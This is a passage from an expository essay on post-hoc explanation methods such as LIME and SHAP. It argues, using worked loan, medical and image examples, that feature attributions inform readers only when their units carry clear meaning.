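# Interpretable features as a precondition for post-hoc explanation, in tables and in raw inputs

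## What does a post-hoc explainer compute?

A post-hoc explainer explains the predictions of an existing machine-learning model without changing the model. The two best-known examples are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). Each takes a single prediction, such as a loan applicant's risk score, and returns a number for each part of the input, indicating how much that part contributed to the prediction. Engineers use such methods to find faults in models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) also mentions uses in medicine, in detecting discrimination, and in advising people whom an automated decision has turned down.

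### Models, features and explanations

A model, for these purposes, is a function $f$ that turns a list of numbers into one number, for instance the probability that a borrower will repay. Each entry in the list is a feature. (A model that sorts inputs into several classes produces one score per class, and an explainer deals with one of those scores at a time.)

In tabular data, each column records the same quantity for every row. Günther and colleagues work with tables in which each feature is a property of a person, such as age, income or blood pressure. Other models receive raw inputs, such as pixels, sensor readings or tokens (words and word fragments), that nobody has turned into named quantities. For example, a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels reaches the model as 65,536 brightness values.

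A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a model estimates a 43-year-old patient's risk of chronic heart disease. Each of the patient's features has a SHAP value, and these values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the model's average score. The SHAP value for age is −0.22.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a different kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that works, but several small changes may work, and Wachter and colleagues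 think offering a few of them is often more helpful.

A toy loan model makes the difference plain. It has two yes-or-no columns, high debt and missed payment. It adds 2 risk points for high debt, 1 for a missed payment, and 2 more if the applicant has both. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no,

$$f(\text{debt},\text{missed}) = 2\cdot\text{debt} + \text{missed} + 2\cdot\text{debt}\cdot\text{missed}.$$

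An applicant with neither a missed payment nor high debt scores 0, and an applicant with both scores 5. If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 2, counterfactual explanations for the second applicant are easy to find. The score would have been 2 without the missed payment and 1 without the high debt, so either change would have secured the loan. Attribution is harder because it has to divide the 5 points between two columns when 2 of them arise only from the combination, and LIME and SHAP divide them differently.

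### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME builds a simple model, called a surrogate model, that imitates the complex model near a single input. The user then interprets the surrogate instead of the complex model. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to run the complex model and collect its outputs, so the same procedure works on a neural network and on a forest of decision trees.

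Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features a model uses from the interpretable representation, the units in which LIME states its explanation. The two can differ greatly. For example, a text classifier may use long vectors of numbers that encode word meanings, while the explanation lists words.

1. **Choose the units.** Somebody divides the input into $d'$ units. For a text, a unit is a distinct word. For an image it is a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels. LIME then writes the input as a binary vector $x'$ with a 1 for every unit that is present.
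2. **Switch units off.** LIME makes many altered copies $z'$ of this vector by turning some of the ones into zeros. It picks at random how many units to keep, and then which.
3. **Map back to a model input.** The model cannot run on $z'$, because it expects a text or a picture. LIME therefore rebuilds a full input $z$ in which the switched-off words are gone or the switched-off superpixels are grey. It runs the model on $z$ and records the score $f(z)$.
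4. **Weight by proximity.** Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls away.
5. **Fit a sparse linear surrogate.** LIME looks for a linear model $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ that predicts the recorded scores from the zeros and ones, using no more than $K$ units.

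In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted squared error, so the surrogate's errors close to $x$ count more than those far away. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and for linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when more than $K$ weights are nonzero. An exact solution is computationally intractable, so LIME approximates it by selecting $K$ units with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then computing their weights by ordinary least squares. The user sees these weights.

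Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. Because these features are readable words, a person can see that the classifier has learned something useless.

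Tables need slightly different treatment, which *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes. By default, LIME cuts each numerical column into ranges. If a column's ranges are below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7, the unit for a row with the value 4 is "between 2 and 7". Switching it off means moving the row to another range, and LIME has to draw a number from that range to run the model. The draw is random, which is one reason two runs of LIME on the same row can disagree. The resulting weight compares lying between 2 and 7 with lying anywhere else. It doesn't measure the difference between 4 and 5. *bLIMEy* points out that a user can skip this conversion for a table and fit the surrogate to the original columns. Images and text must be converted into units of some kind.

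The loan model is small enough to work through by hand. Its units are "high debt" and "missed payment", and switching one off means changing yes to no, so there are four possible vectors. The model's scores are 5 with both units on, 2 with debt alone, 1 with the missed payment alone and 0 with neither. If each switched-off unit halves the weight, the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼, which LIME's exponential formula produces exactly for a suitable $\sigma$. The best linear surrogate with a constant term then has coefficients of about 3.33 for debt and 2.33 for the missed payment, and a constant of about −0.89.

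These numbers add up to 4.78, but the applicant's score is 5. No linear surrogate can match all four scores, because a sum of separate effects cannot include the 2 extra points for the combination. The fit therefore spreads the error across the scores in a way that depends on $\sigma$. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the applicant with neither problem barely affects the fit, and the weights approach 4 for debt and 3 for the missed payment. These are the drops in score from removing only that problem from the applicant who has both.

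### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weighting and penalty were rules of thumb and that its numbers therefore need not add up to the prediction. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from cooperative game theory, the study of players who can gain by acting together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it has become central to the field. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In an explanation, the features are the players, and the prediction is what they jointly produce.

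To compute the value, imagine the features joining one at a time. Each is credited with the change in the score at the moment it joins, and the Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The loan model has two orders, starting from a baseline applicant who has neither problem and scores 0:

| Order of joining | Credit to high debt | Credit to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payment | 2 | 3 |
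| Missed payment, then debt | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The column added last gets the 2 extra points. Averaging over the orders splits these points evenly, so debt gets 3 points (its own 2 plus 1) and the missed payment gets 2 (its own 1 plus 1). The total is 5, as it should be.

For $d$ features, let $N$ be the set of all of them and let $v(S)$ stand for the score when only the features in a subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

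$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because those members can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways.

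What remains is to define $v$ for a machine-learning model, and for this Lundberg and Lee use the same device as LIME. They describe the input by a simplified binary vector with $M$ entries, and introduce a mapping $h_x$ that turns any such vector $z'$ back into something the model can take. A 1 keeps the corresponding part of $x$, a 0 replaces it with something that represents its absence, and the vector for the original input maps back to $x$ itself. The value of a subset is then $f(h_x(z'))$, with ones in $z'$ for the members of the subset. The explanation is once more a linear function of zeros and ones,

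$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i ,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the score with everything switched off.

Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley values on the grounds that only they meet three requirements. The attributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a unit missing from the input must get zero (missingness), and a unit's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before (consistency). However, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) constructs another rule that meets the same requirements but always credits the units in one fixed order. On the loan model, such a rule can give debt 4 points and the missed payment 1, or produce the other split, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. Excluding it requires adding symmetry, which means that two units with identical effects receive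 identical attributions. After adding symmetry and repairing the wording of the other requirements and the weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed SHAP formula, van Batenburg proved that only Shapley values meet the requirements. Few users of SHAP would object to symmetry, so its omission matters more for the proof than for practice.

SHAP also turns out to be closer to LIME than the formula suggests. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression of LIME's form yields the Shapley values if one drops the penalty $\Omega$ and gives a vector with $|z'|$ ones the weight

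$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

This weight is infinite when all units are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases. In the loan example, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two attributions must sum to 5. Debt alone scores 2 and the missed payment alone scores 1. These two cases have equal weight, so the closest fit with a sum of 5 attributes 3 to debt and 2 to the missed payment. Lundberg and Lee call this procedure Kernel SHAP.

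The regression helps because exact computation soon becomes slow. There are $2^d$ subsets, which means 4 for the loan model but 1,048,576 for a table with 20 columns. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, classifies the general problem as NP-hard, which means nobody expects to find a method that stays fast on every large case. Software therefore samples some of the subsets at random, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling as one reason SHAP can produce different explanations for the same case.

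### Units and removal rules

LIME and SHAP both run the model on inputs with parts removed. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee found this procedure in 26 explanation methods, and described each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarizes the results. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A loan model with two columns needs two values, so if the explainer withholds one, it has to substitute another, and the replacement affects the explanation.

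The simplest rule replaces missing values with a fixed baseline, such as zero, the average of each column, or the applicant with neither problem. It runs the model only once per subset, but according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice among zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attributions. Another rule draws the missing values from a collection of real rows and averages the model's scores. A conditional version of that rule averages only over rows that match the applicant on the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the plain and conditional averages are equal only when the features are statistically independent.

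The loan model shows how much an explanation can depend on the removal rule, which is the only thing that changes between rows. The applicant has both problems and scores 5 in every row. In the last two rows, half the background population has neither problem and half has both.

| What replaces a removed feature | Score with both removed | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an applicant with neither problem | 0 | 3 | 2 |
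| Value of an applicant with high debt only | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the population | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Conditional average over the population | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All four rows contain correct Shapley values. When the comparison is an applicant who also has high debt, debt gets a value of zero because the two people do not differ in it. The plain average runs the model on applicants with only one of the two problems, and this population has no such applicants. The conditional average avoids this, but it cannot distinguish the two columns, because in this population each determines the other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as the standard, while the table masker in SHAP's own software uses the plain average over a background table, limited to 100 rows by default.

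The list of units is also an input to the calculation. van Batenburg gives the example of a 256-by-256 picture cut into four square superpixels. A binary vector of length four determines which squares keep their pixels and which turn black, so 16 runs of the model cover every case. With one unit per pixel, there would be $2^{65{,}536}$ cases. The four-square version is easy to compute, but it can assign credit only to squares, and blackening a square is a questionable way to represent its absence. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded a related limit of LIME's image units. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

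In software, the user can make both decisions by writing a function. SHAP's documentation page *Using a custom masker* gives a working example for a table. The function multiplies a row by a vector of zeros and ones and returns the row with every switched-off entry set to zero. SHAP then computes attributions for whatever entries the row contains. It needs no column names, and the arithmetic is the same whether an entry holds a person's income or the brightness of one pixel.

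## Why would an explanation need features that mean something?

The same holds for the loan model. If the bank renames its two columns V1 and V2, the applicant still scores 5, and SHAP still assigns 3 points to one column and 2 to the other. But the applicant can't tell from "V1: 3, V2: 2" whether to pay off a debt or dispute a payment record, and a regulator can't tell whether the bank used information it shouldn't have. Wrong labels do even more harm. If someone swaps the names "high debt" and "missed payment", the numbers stay the same but the applicant gets a false explanation. The explainer can't detect the swap, because the meaning of a column comes from outside the calculation.

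The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A feature attribution is a list of pairs, each made up of a unit and a number.
2. A pair informs a reader about the prediction only if the reader knows what the unit refers to.
3. To know this, the reader needs the unit to have a definite meaning, and needs a reliable way to translate that meaning into their own terms.
4. Therefore an attribution informs a reader only if its units have such meanings and translations.

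The first premise follows from the definition of an attribution. The argument depends mainly on the second, and people who design attribution methods accept something close to it. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) starts from the observation that "A caused B" implies that B would not have happened without A. Every attribution method therefore relies on some change to the input, and the change should affect a feature that people can understand if the explanation is to be intelligible. An applicant can picture the situation described by "Without the missed payment, the score would have been 2", but not the one described by "With V2 set to 0, the score would have been 2".

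An explanation needs features that mean something so that a person can understand it. The explainer itself can run on any input. The claim that an explainer "works on any kind of data" doesn't distinguish between running and producing a result people can understand. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) attributes the versatility of explainers like LIME to the interpretable representation. There are many ways to choose its units. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts any aggregation or description of the input as a feature. For a photograph of a cat, the units could be square patches, superpixels, or attributes such as "furry" and "two ears". An explainer can score all of these, but a list of attributes is much easier to read than a list of patches.

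### Decomposability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave an early version of this requirement for models that people can understand directly, without a post-hoc explainer. He described one form of transparency, decomposability, in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton pointed out that decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered features. A linear model of V1 to V28 fails this test even though anyone can read its 28 weights. *xMICD* (2026), which develops features for clinical models from diagnosis codes, likewise notes that even linear regression can be hard to interpret if its inputs lack a clear meaning.

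Lipton treated post-hoc explanations separately from transparency, so applying decomposability to LIME and SHAP takes a further step. That step is short because both methods state their explanations as small linear models, and a reader needs to know what such a model's inputs are to interpret its weights.

LIME uses an interpretable representation because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to be easy to understand, which they noted is "not necessarily true of the features used by the model". They also limited the number of features, because no user can be expected to follow an explanation when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, even if each feature is clear on its own.

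Raw inputs can be meaningful. Lipton thought that deep networks could have an advantage in decomposability because they often take raw or lightly processed inputs, while linear models need heavily engineered features to compete. His example was clinical time series, where the raw inputs are measurements that a doctor knows well. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report a similar experience in cybersecurity in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. Their model flagged possible attacks using features such as the number of failed requests to the internet's address system, but security analysts found the relevant lines of the original logs more useful because they were familiar and showed which domains to investigate. These examples don't extend to pixels. An input is meaningful if the reader knows the quantity it represents, and processing can make that quantity more or less familiar.

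Sokol and Flach emphasise that the choice of units also determines which question the explanation answers. Take a food product with 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the unit is that exact value, products with 0 and with 100 grams both count as lacking it. If the unit is "high sugar content", the product with 100 grams has it too. The second unit is closer to how people think about food. Sokol and Flach add that table columns often need no interpretable representation, since people can usually understand them already.

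Zytek and colleagues write that, in their experience, models are "only as interpretable as their features". They also reviewed 106 papers, published since 2015, that mention interpretable features or an equivalent phrase. Of these, 47 discuss or claim the importance of such features and 18 state that their methods rely on them to be effective, but only 30 define or measure what makes a feature interpretable.

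### Semantic match

*Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the third premise. It responds to critics who wanted to keep feature attribution out of medical guidelines, often because of misleading heatmaps. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. Someone who sees colour on a dog's head will probably assume that the model identified the dog by its head, but a nearly identical heatmap can accompany an absurd classification, such as "flute" for a picture of a husky. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same problem with attributions, which show a location but leave people to guess what kind of feature the model used there.

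Cinà and colleagues argue that an explanation needs a clearly defined meaning and an unambiguous translation into human terms with the same, or very nearly the same, meaning. They draw this as a diagram with two routes between an explanation and states of the world, one through the machine's encoding and the other through the reader's concepts. A semantic match exists when both routes lead to the same cases. The dog example has no semantic match because the heatmap also appears in cases where nobody would use the concept "dog's head".

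They then turn the diagram into a test. Let $M(f,x,y)$ be the explanation that a method $M$ produces for model $f$ on input $x$ with output $y$, and let $e$ be the explanation in front of the reader. The reader has a hypothesis $\theta$ about what $e$ means, for example that it highlights the animal's tail. The test asks whether every case with an explanation similar to $e$ is a case of $\theta$, and whether every case of $\theta$ has an explanation similar to $e$. If both answers are yes, then

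$$\{(x,y) : M(f,x,y)\approx e\}=\{(x,y) : \theta \text{ holds for } (x,y)\}.$$

The second half of the test is strict. A model might identify one dog by its tail and another, whose tail is also visible, by its head. The heatmaps would then differ, and the hypothesis would fail even though the reader was right about the first dog. Cinà and colleagues offered only a conceptual sketch, which *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023) later turned into a direct test.

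They think most of this effort is unnecessary for tables. They call the single entries of an input its low-level features, and patterns across several entries its high-level features. A systolic blood pressure of 180 is a low-level feature, and a clinician learns something from it without seeing any other entry in the patient's record. A brightness of 180 in one pixel is also a low-level feature, but it doesn't help decide whether the picture shows a dog, which requires a pattern of many pixels.

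The comparison also shows that the third premise needs careful reading. In one sense, a pixel has a definite meaning, which is the brightness at a certain point in the picture. But a reader cannot work out how that brightness bears on the prediction without the neighbouring pixels. A useful unit therefore has to mean something relevant to the prediction by itself.

Suppose a risk model is applied to hospital records, and its explainer ranks systolic blood pressure as the factor that most increases a patient's risk. The importance score clearly refers to systolic blood pressure, which any trained user understands, so a clinician can argue with the explanation. She may agree that the reading is worrying, or she may know that it is a side effect of medication she can control and discount the risk score accordingly. Cinà and colleagues stress that this doesn't depend on how the explainer calculates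 importance or on whether the importance score is sensible. A semantic match only establishes what that score refers to. They illustrate the idea with Pacmed Critical, a tool at Amsterdam University Medical Center that predicts adverse outcomes after patients leave intensive care and lists the features that raise or lower the risk.

Tables also have high-level features, and the exemption doesn't apply to them. Medical records, for example, often include creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter. A certain pattern across the two indicates a stage of kidney damage. If both columns receive large attributions, a doctor may conclude that the model has detected kidney damage. That conclusion is a hypothesis about a pattern, and it needs testing as much as the dog's tail does, because the columns themselves support only separate claims about creatinine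 and eGFR.

### Any function, given a translation

One could object that meaning is always available in principle. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability with a diagram much like the one for semantic match. A model $m$ is interpretable to a user if there is a translation $\tau$ into the user's terms such that the user's own reasoning $h$ always arrives at the translated output:

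$$h(\tau(x))=\tau(m(x)) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

In their example, a model receives two numbers that describe a printed digit, either 0 or 1. For a black 0, both inputs are 0 and the output is 1. An explanation can translate the first input as "is a one", the second as "is red" and the output as "is even". The user then reads "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is even, and agrees with the model. The wording of the labels doesn't matter, so the Latin "unum" would work as well as "one". But a translation that turns both values of the first input into "is a one" fails, because the user can no longer tell the two digits apart.

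Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that any function is interpretable on this definition, provided someone finds a suitable $\tau$ and $h$. But they point out that to verify the equation directly, a user has to check every possible input. Even for black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{30}$. To make checking feasible, the user needs a much smaller set of variables that keep the relevant information and correspond to human concepts.

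A later paper by the same group, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It requires a model's variables to have the same meaning for the model and the user. According to the paper, this explains why people consider even a decision tree uninterpretable when it operates on single pixels. The paper also rejects feature attribution for a separate reason. Attribution works with the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a smaller set of variables containing all the relevant information, so checking that a user can predict the model remains intractable. By that standard, LIME and SHAP would fail even on tables with well-named columns. The standard is very demanding, however. An applicant who learns that a missed payment added 2 points to her score has learned something about the bank's decision in her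 case, even though she cannot predict its other decisions.

### Objections

Whether a feature means something depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this, and Cinà and colleagues say the same of semantic match: a nephrologist has no trouble understanding eGFR, while most patients do. Zytek and colleagues distinguish developers, who mostly want to see the features exactly as the model uses them, from decision makers such as social workers and doctors, who usually need features that describe the world. An attribution can therefore be informative for one person and useless for another, so the conclusion of the argument should specify the reader. Some features are uninformative for every reader, though, since no amount of medical or technical training makes the brightness of one pixel informative about pneumonia.

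Readers can also learn new meanings. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. They cite research by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is good evidence that people can learn to use a unit that has no name yet. But the grandmasters learned general concepts in a field where they were already among the world's best, and Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to succeed only when the learner is able to grasp the concept. They also suggest that attributions may disappoint people partly because pixels are an unnatural medium for explanations. People may never be able to learn some features. According to *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021), people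 can understand an explanation only as far as they can perceive its features, and neural networks tend to rely on very fine image detail that people perceive poorly, for instance when they separate real faces from generated ones.

Another objection is that familiar feature names can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Rojanaworarit (2020), in *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox*, simulated such a case with 320 patients who have chronic lung disease. Half had a flu vaccination, mostly those with severe disease. The table gives the share of patients who caught a respiratory infection.

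| Patients | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe disease | 15% | 30% |
| Severe disease | 58% | 70% |
| All | 47.5% | 40% |

Vaccinated patients do better within each severity group but worse overall, because three quarters of them have severe disease, compared with one quarter of the unvaccinated. The coefficient for vaccination is +0.08 in a model that uses vaccination alone and −0.14 in a model that also includes severity. For a linear model, SHAP with the plain average as its removal rule multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Here the average is 0.5, so the correct SHAP value for vaccination in a vaccinated patient is +0.04 for the first model and −0.07 for the second.

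Real data can look similar. In Finland in 2013/14, vaccinated people aged 65 to 100 needed hospital care for acute respiratory infections at a 43 per cent higher rate than unvaccinated people. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, adjusted for age, sex, earlier vaccination, past nights in hospital and chronic illness, and estimated that vaccination reduced the risk by 6 per cent.

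The objection is right that a meaningful name does not make an explanation safe, but the argument is only that meaning is necessary. In the flu example, the reader knows exactly what "vaccinated" refers to, and the error comes from mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about vaccines. The name even helps to uncover the error, because a doctor who sees vaccination raising the risk of infection has a reason to ask which other columns the model received, and she would have no such reason if she saw only "V2: +0.04".

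Cinà and colleagues note that an explanation with a perfect semantic match may still be unfaithful to the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared attributions with placebo explanations in a large experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. The attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

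Developers seem to be a more serious exception, because they can use attributions without interpreting them. An engineer can drop every column whose attribution is always close to zero, or notice that a new version of the model relies on column 14 far more than the old one did. She only needs to be able to tell the columns apart. The second premise is too strong for such uses, so it should be limited to readers who want to know why the model made a prediction.

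Finding a model's faults usually requires knowing what its features mean. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case in which patient ID was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in the training and validation data. A model could exploit this correlation and look accurate until it was applied to new patients. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation would expose the problem, because "patient ID" would appear among the reasons for a prediction. That works because the column has a name. If the explanation gave a large attribution to "column 14" instead, a reader couldn't tell whether the column held patient IDs or the best laboratory test in the table. An engineer might notice that every patient has a different value and guess that the values are IDs, but she would then be supplying the missing label herself.

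Finally, some explanations don't use named features at all. Software can justify a network's diagnosis by showing the earlier cases with the most similar activations inside the network, a method that Lipton traces to Caruana and colleagues in 1999. Doctors similarly support treatment plans with case studies. A radiologist can look at a scan and the five most similar earlier ones without knowing anything about pixels or activations.

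This limits the argument to attributions and related methods, such as counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is useful only to someone who knows that the number is an income. But showing similar cases doesn't fully explain a prediction. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) observes that when an image is explained by a similar example, people can interpret the example in very different ways, because it doesn't show what the model represents in the relationship between the two images. Two scans may be similar in the shape of a tumour or in the scanner settings. Similar cases also help only if a person can make sense of a whole case. People can interpret scans, but five similar rows of V1 to V28 values are no easier to interpret than one.

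### An assumption about other kinds of data

If attributions need meaningful units, then explaining a model of images or text means finding such units first. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this step in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, which covers models that are interpretable by design. They require every attribute in the data to have a meaning that is clear to the user without further explanation. Columns such as age and salary typically qualify, but pixel values and fragments of words do not, so Guidotti and colleagues look for a "minimal interpretable unit", which could be a single feature, a group of features or an entire case, depending on the data and the task.

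They then assume that for any kind of data, including images, text, time series, shopping baskets and GPS tracks, it is possible to find or construct features that can be treated like the columns of a table. They repeat this assumption when they introduce their families of models. It allows one definition of a linear model or a decision rule to apply to every kind of data. They give examples of possible constructed features, such as a lesion in a scan, the subject of a sentence or a peak in a signal, but do not prove that suitable features always exist.

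## Why do table columns suit explainers better than pixels or words?

Guidotti and colleagues want features for every kind of data that behave like table columns, and columns do make an explainer's work unusually easy. Four properties matter:

1. A column has a meaning by itself. A reader can interpret its attribution without looking at the others.
2. A column keeps its meaning in every row. People can therefore compare two applicants' explanations, or combine thousands of them.
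3. Another row can supply a replacement value. LIME and SHAP have to remove features, and a stranger's income is still a possible income.
4. A table usually has few enough columns to list. People can read 20 labelled numbers, and Shapley values get harder to compute with every extra column.

Single pixels do badly on all four. Words do better, since "refund" means something by itself and a letter contains only a few hundred words. But the fifth word of one letter doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, and swapping the two usually produces nonsense. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) says that LIME and SHAP work well on tables but are less intuitive on images, which have no "predefined, discrete features".

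Storing data in a table doesn't create these properties. If 28 by 28 pixel images are saved as a table with 784 columns, the columns are as hard to interpret as the pixels were. Ordinary tables can also lack these properties. If one hospital records height in centimetres and another in inches, the same number in a combined "height" column can mean two different heights.

Some tables are also very wide. *Beyond Importance Scores* (Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues, 2021) uses one table with 341 features for predicting lung cancer and another with the activity of about 1,800 genes. Instead of reading all 1,800 attributions, a biologist can look up the ten genes with the largest ones, because each gene name makes sense on its own. She would learn almost nothing from the ten most important pixels of a photograph.

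### From single rows to a ranking of columns

An attribution explains one prediction, but engineers and regulators often want to know which columns matter to a model overall. If columns keep their meaning, the simplest answer is an average. With $N$ rows, and $\phi_j^{(i)}$ as the attribution of column $j$ in row $i$, the global importance of the column is

$$\Phi_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr| .$$

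The bars use absolute SHAP values because a column that raises some scores and lowers others could otherwise appear unimportant. For a linear model with the population average as the baseline, each column's signed SHAP values average to exactly zero.

Here is the calculation for the loan model, with one applicant of each type and the applicant with neither problem as the baseline:

| Applicant | High debt | Missed payment |
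|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 3 | 2 |
| High debt only | 2 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Average size | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Debt affects this model's predictions more than missed payments do, at least for this mix of applicants. *Explainable AI for Trees: From Local Explanations to Global Understanding* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) builds on the same idea for models made of many decision trees.

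Averaging contributions over all cases can hide a column that matters a great deal to a few people. If a bankruptcy adds 5 points but only 2 applicants in 100 have one, its average contribution is 0.1 points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore groups similar attributions and describes each group of cases separately. It treats each attribution as a weighted ranking of features, and these rankings can be compared because "every feature appears in every attribution along the same dimension". The method is explicitly for features with well-defined meanings, rather than the inputs of speech and image models.

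Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark. In 100 photographs, the watermark appears in 100 different places, and each heatmap correctly gives it a weight of 1. The average heatmap has a weight of only 0.01 in each of those places, so the model appears to rely slightly on many parts of the image rather than heavily on the watermark. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) warns that averaging would obscure this kind of shortcut.

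The problem is that the content of each position changes between inputs, and it disappears when that content is fixed. *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (2021) averages heatmaps pixel by pixel across aligned images, where a given position shows the same thing in every image. *VG-TIE* (2026) turns tables into pictures so that an image network can classify them, and gives each column a fixed pixel position. To score a column for one row, it multiplies the heatmap's value at that position by the pixel's brightness. It then averages the scores over all rows to rank the columns, even though the network received only pictures.

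For ordinary photographs, one has to average attributions over something other than positions. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) uses variables inside a network, each trained to capture one way in which the images vary, and averages their attributions over 200 images. Superpixels can't be averaged this way because LIME segments each photograph separately, so segment 17 may be an ear in one picture and sky in the next. Sokol and Flach describe such units for images and text as valid only for the input they were made for. With text, one can average over every occurrence of a word such as "refund", but the average will combine "no refund" with "full refund".

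### Mixing the columns

There is also some experimental evidence that columns are special, and it comes from deliberately mixing them. Take two columns, age and weight, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every patient is then a point in a plane. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives two new columns:

$$u=\frac{\text{age}+\text{weight}}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{\text{weight}-\text{age}}{\sqrt2}.$$

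The rotation moves a patient of above-average age and average weight from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71). Distances between patients stay the same, and anyone who knows the angle can rotate the points back, so no information is lost. But each new column mixes age and weight.

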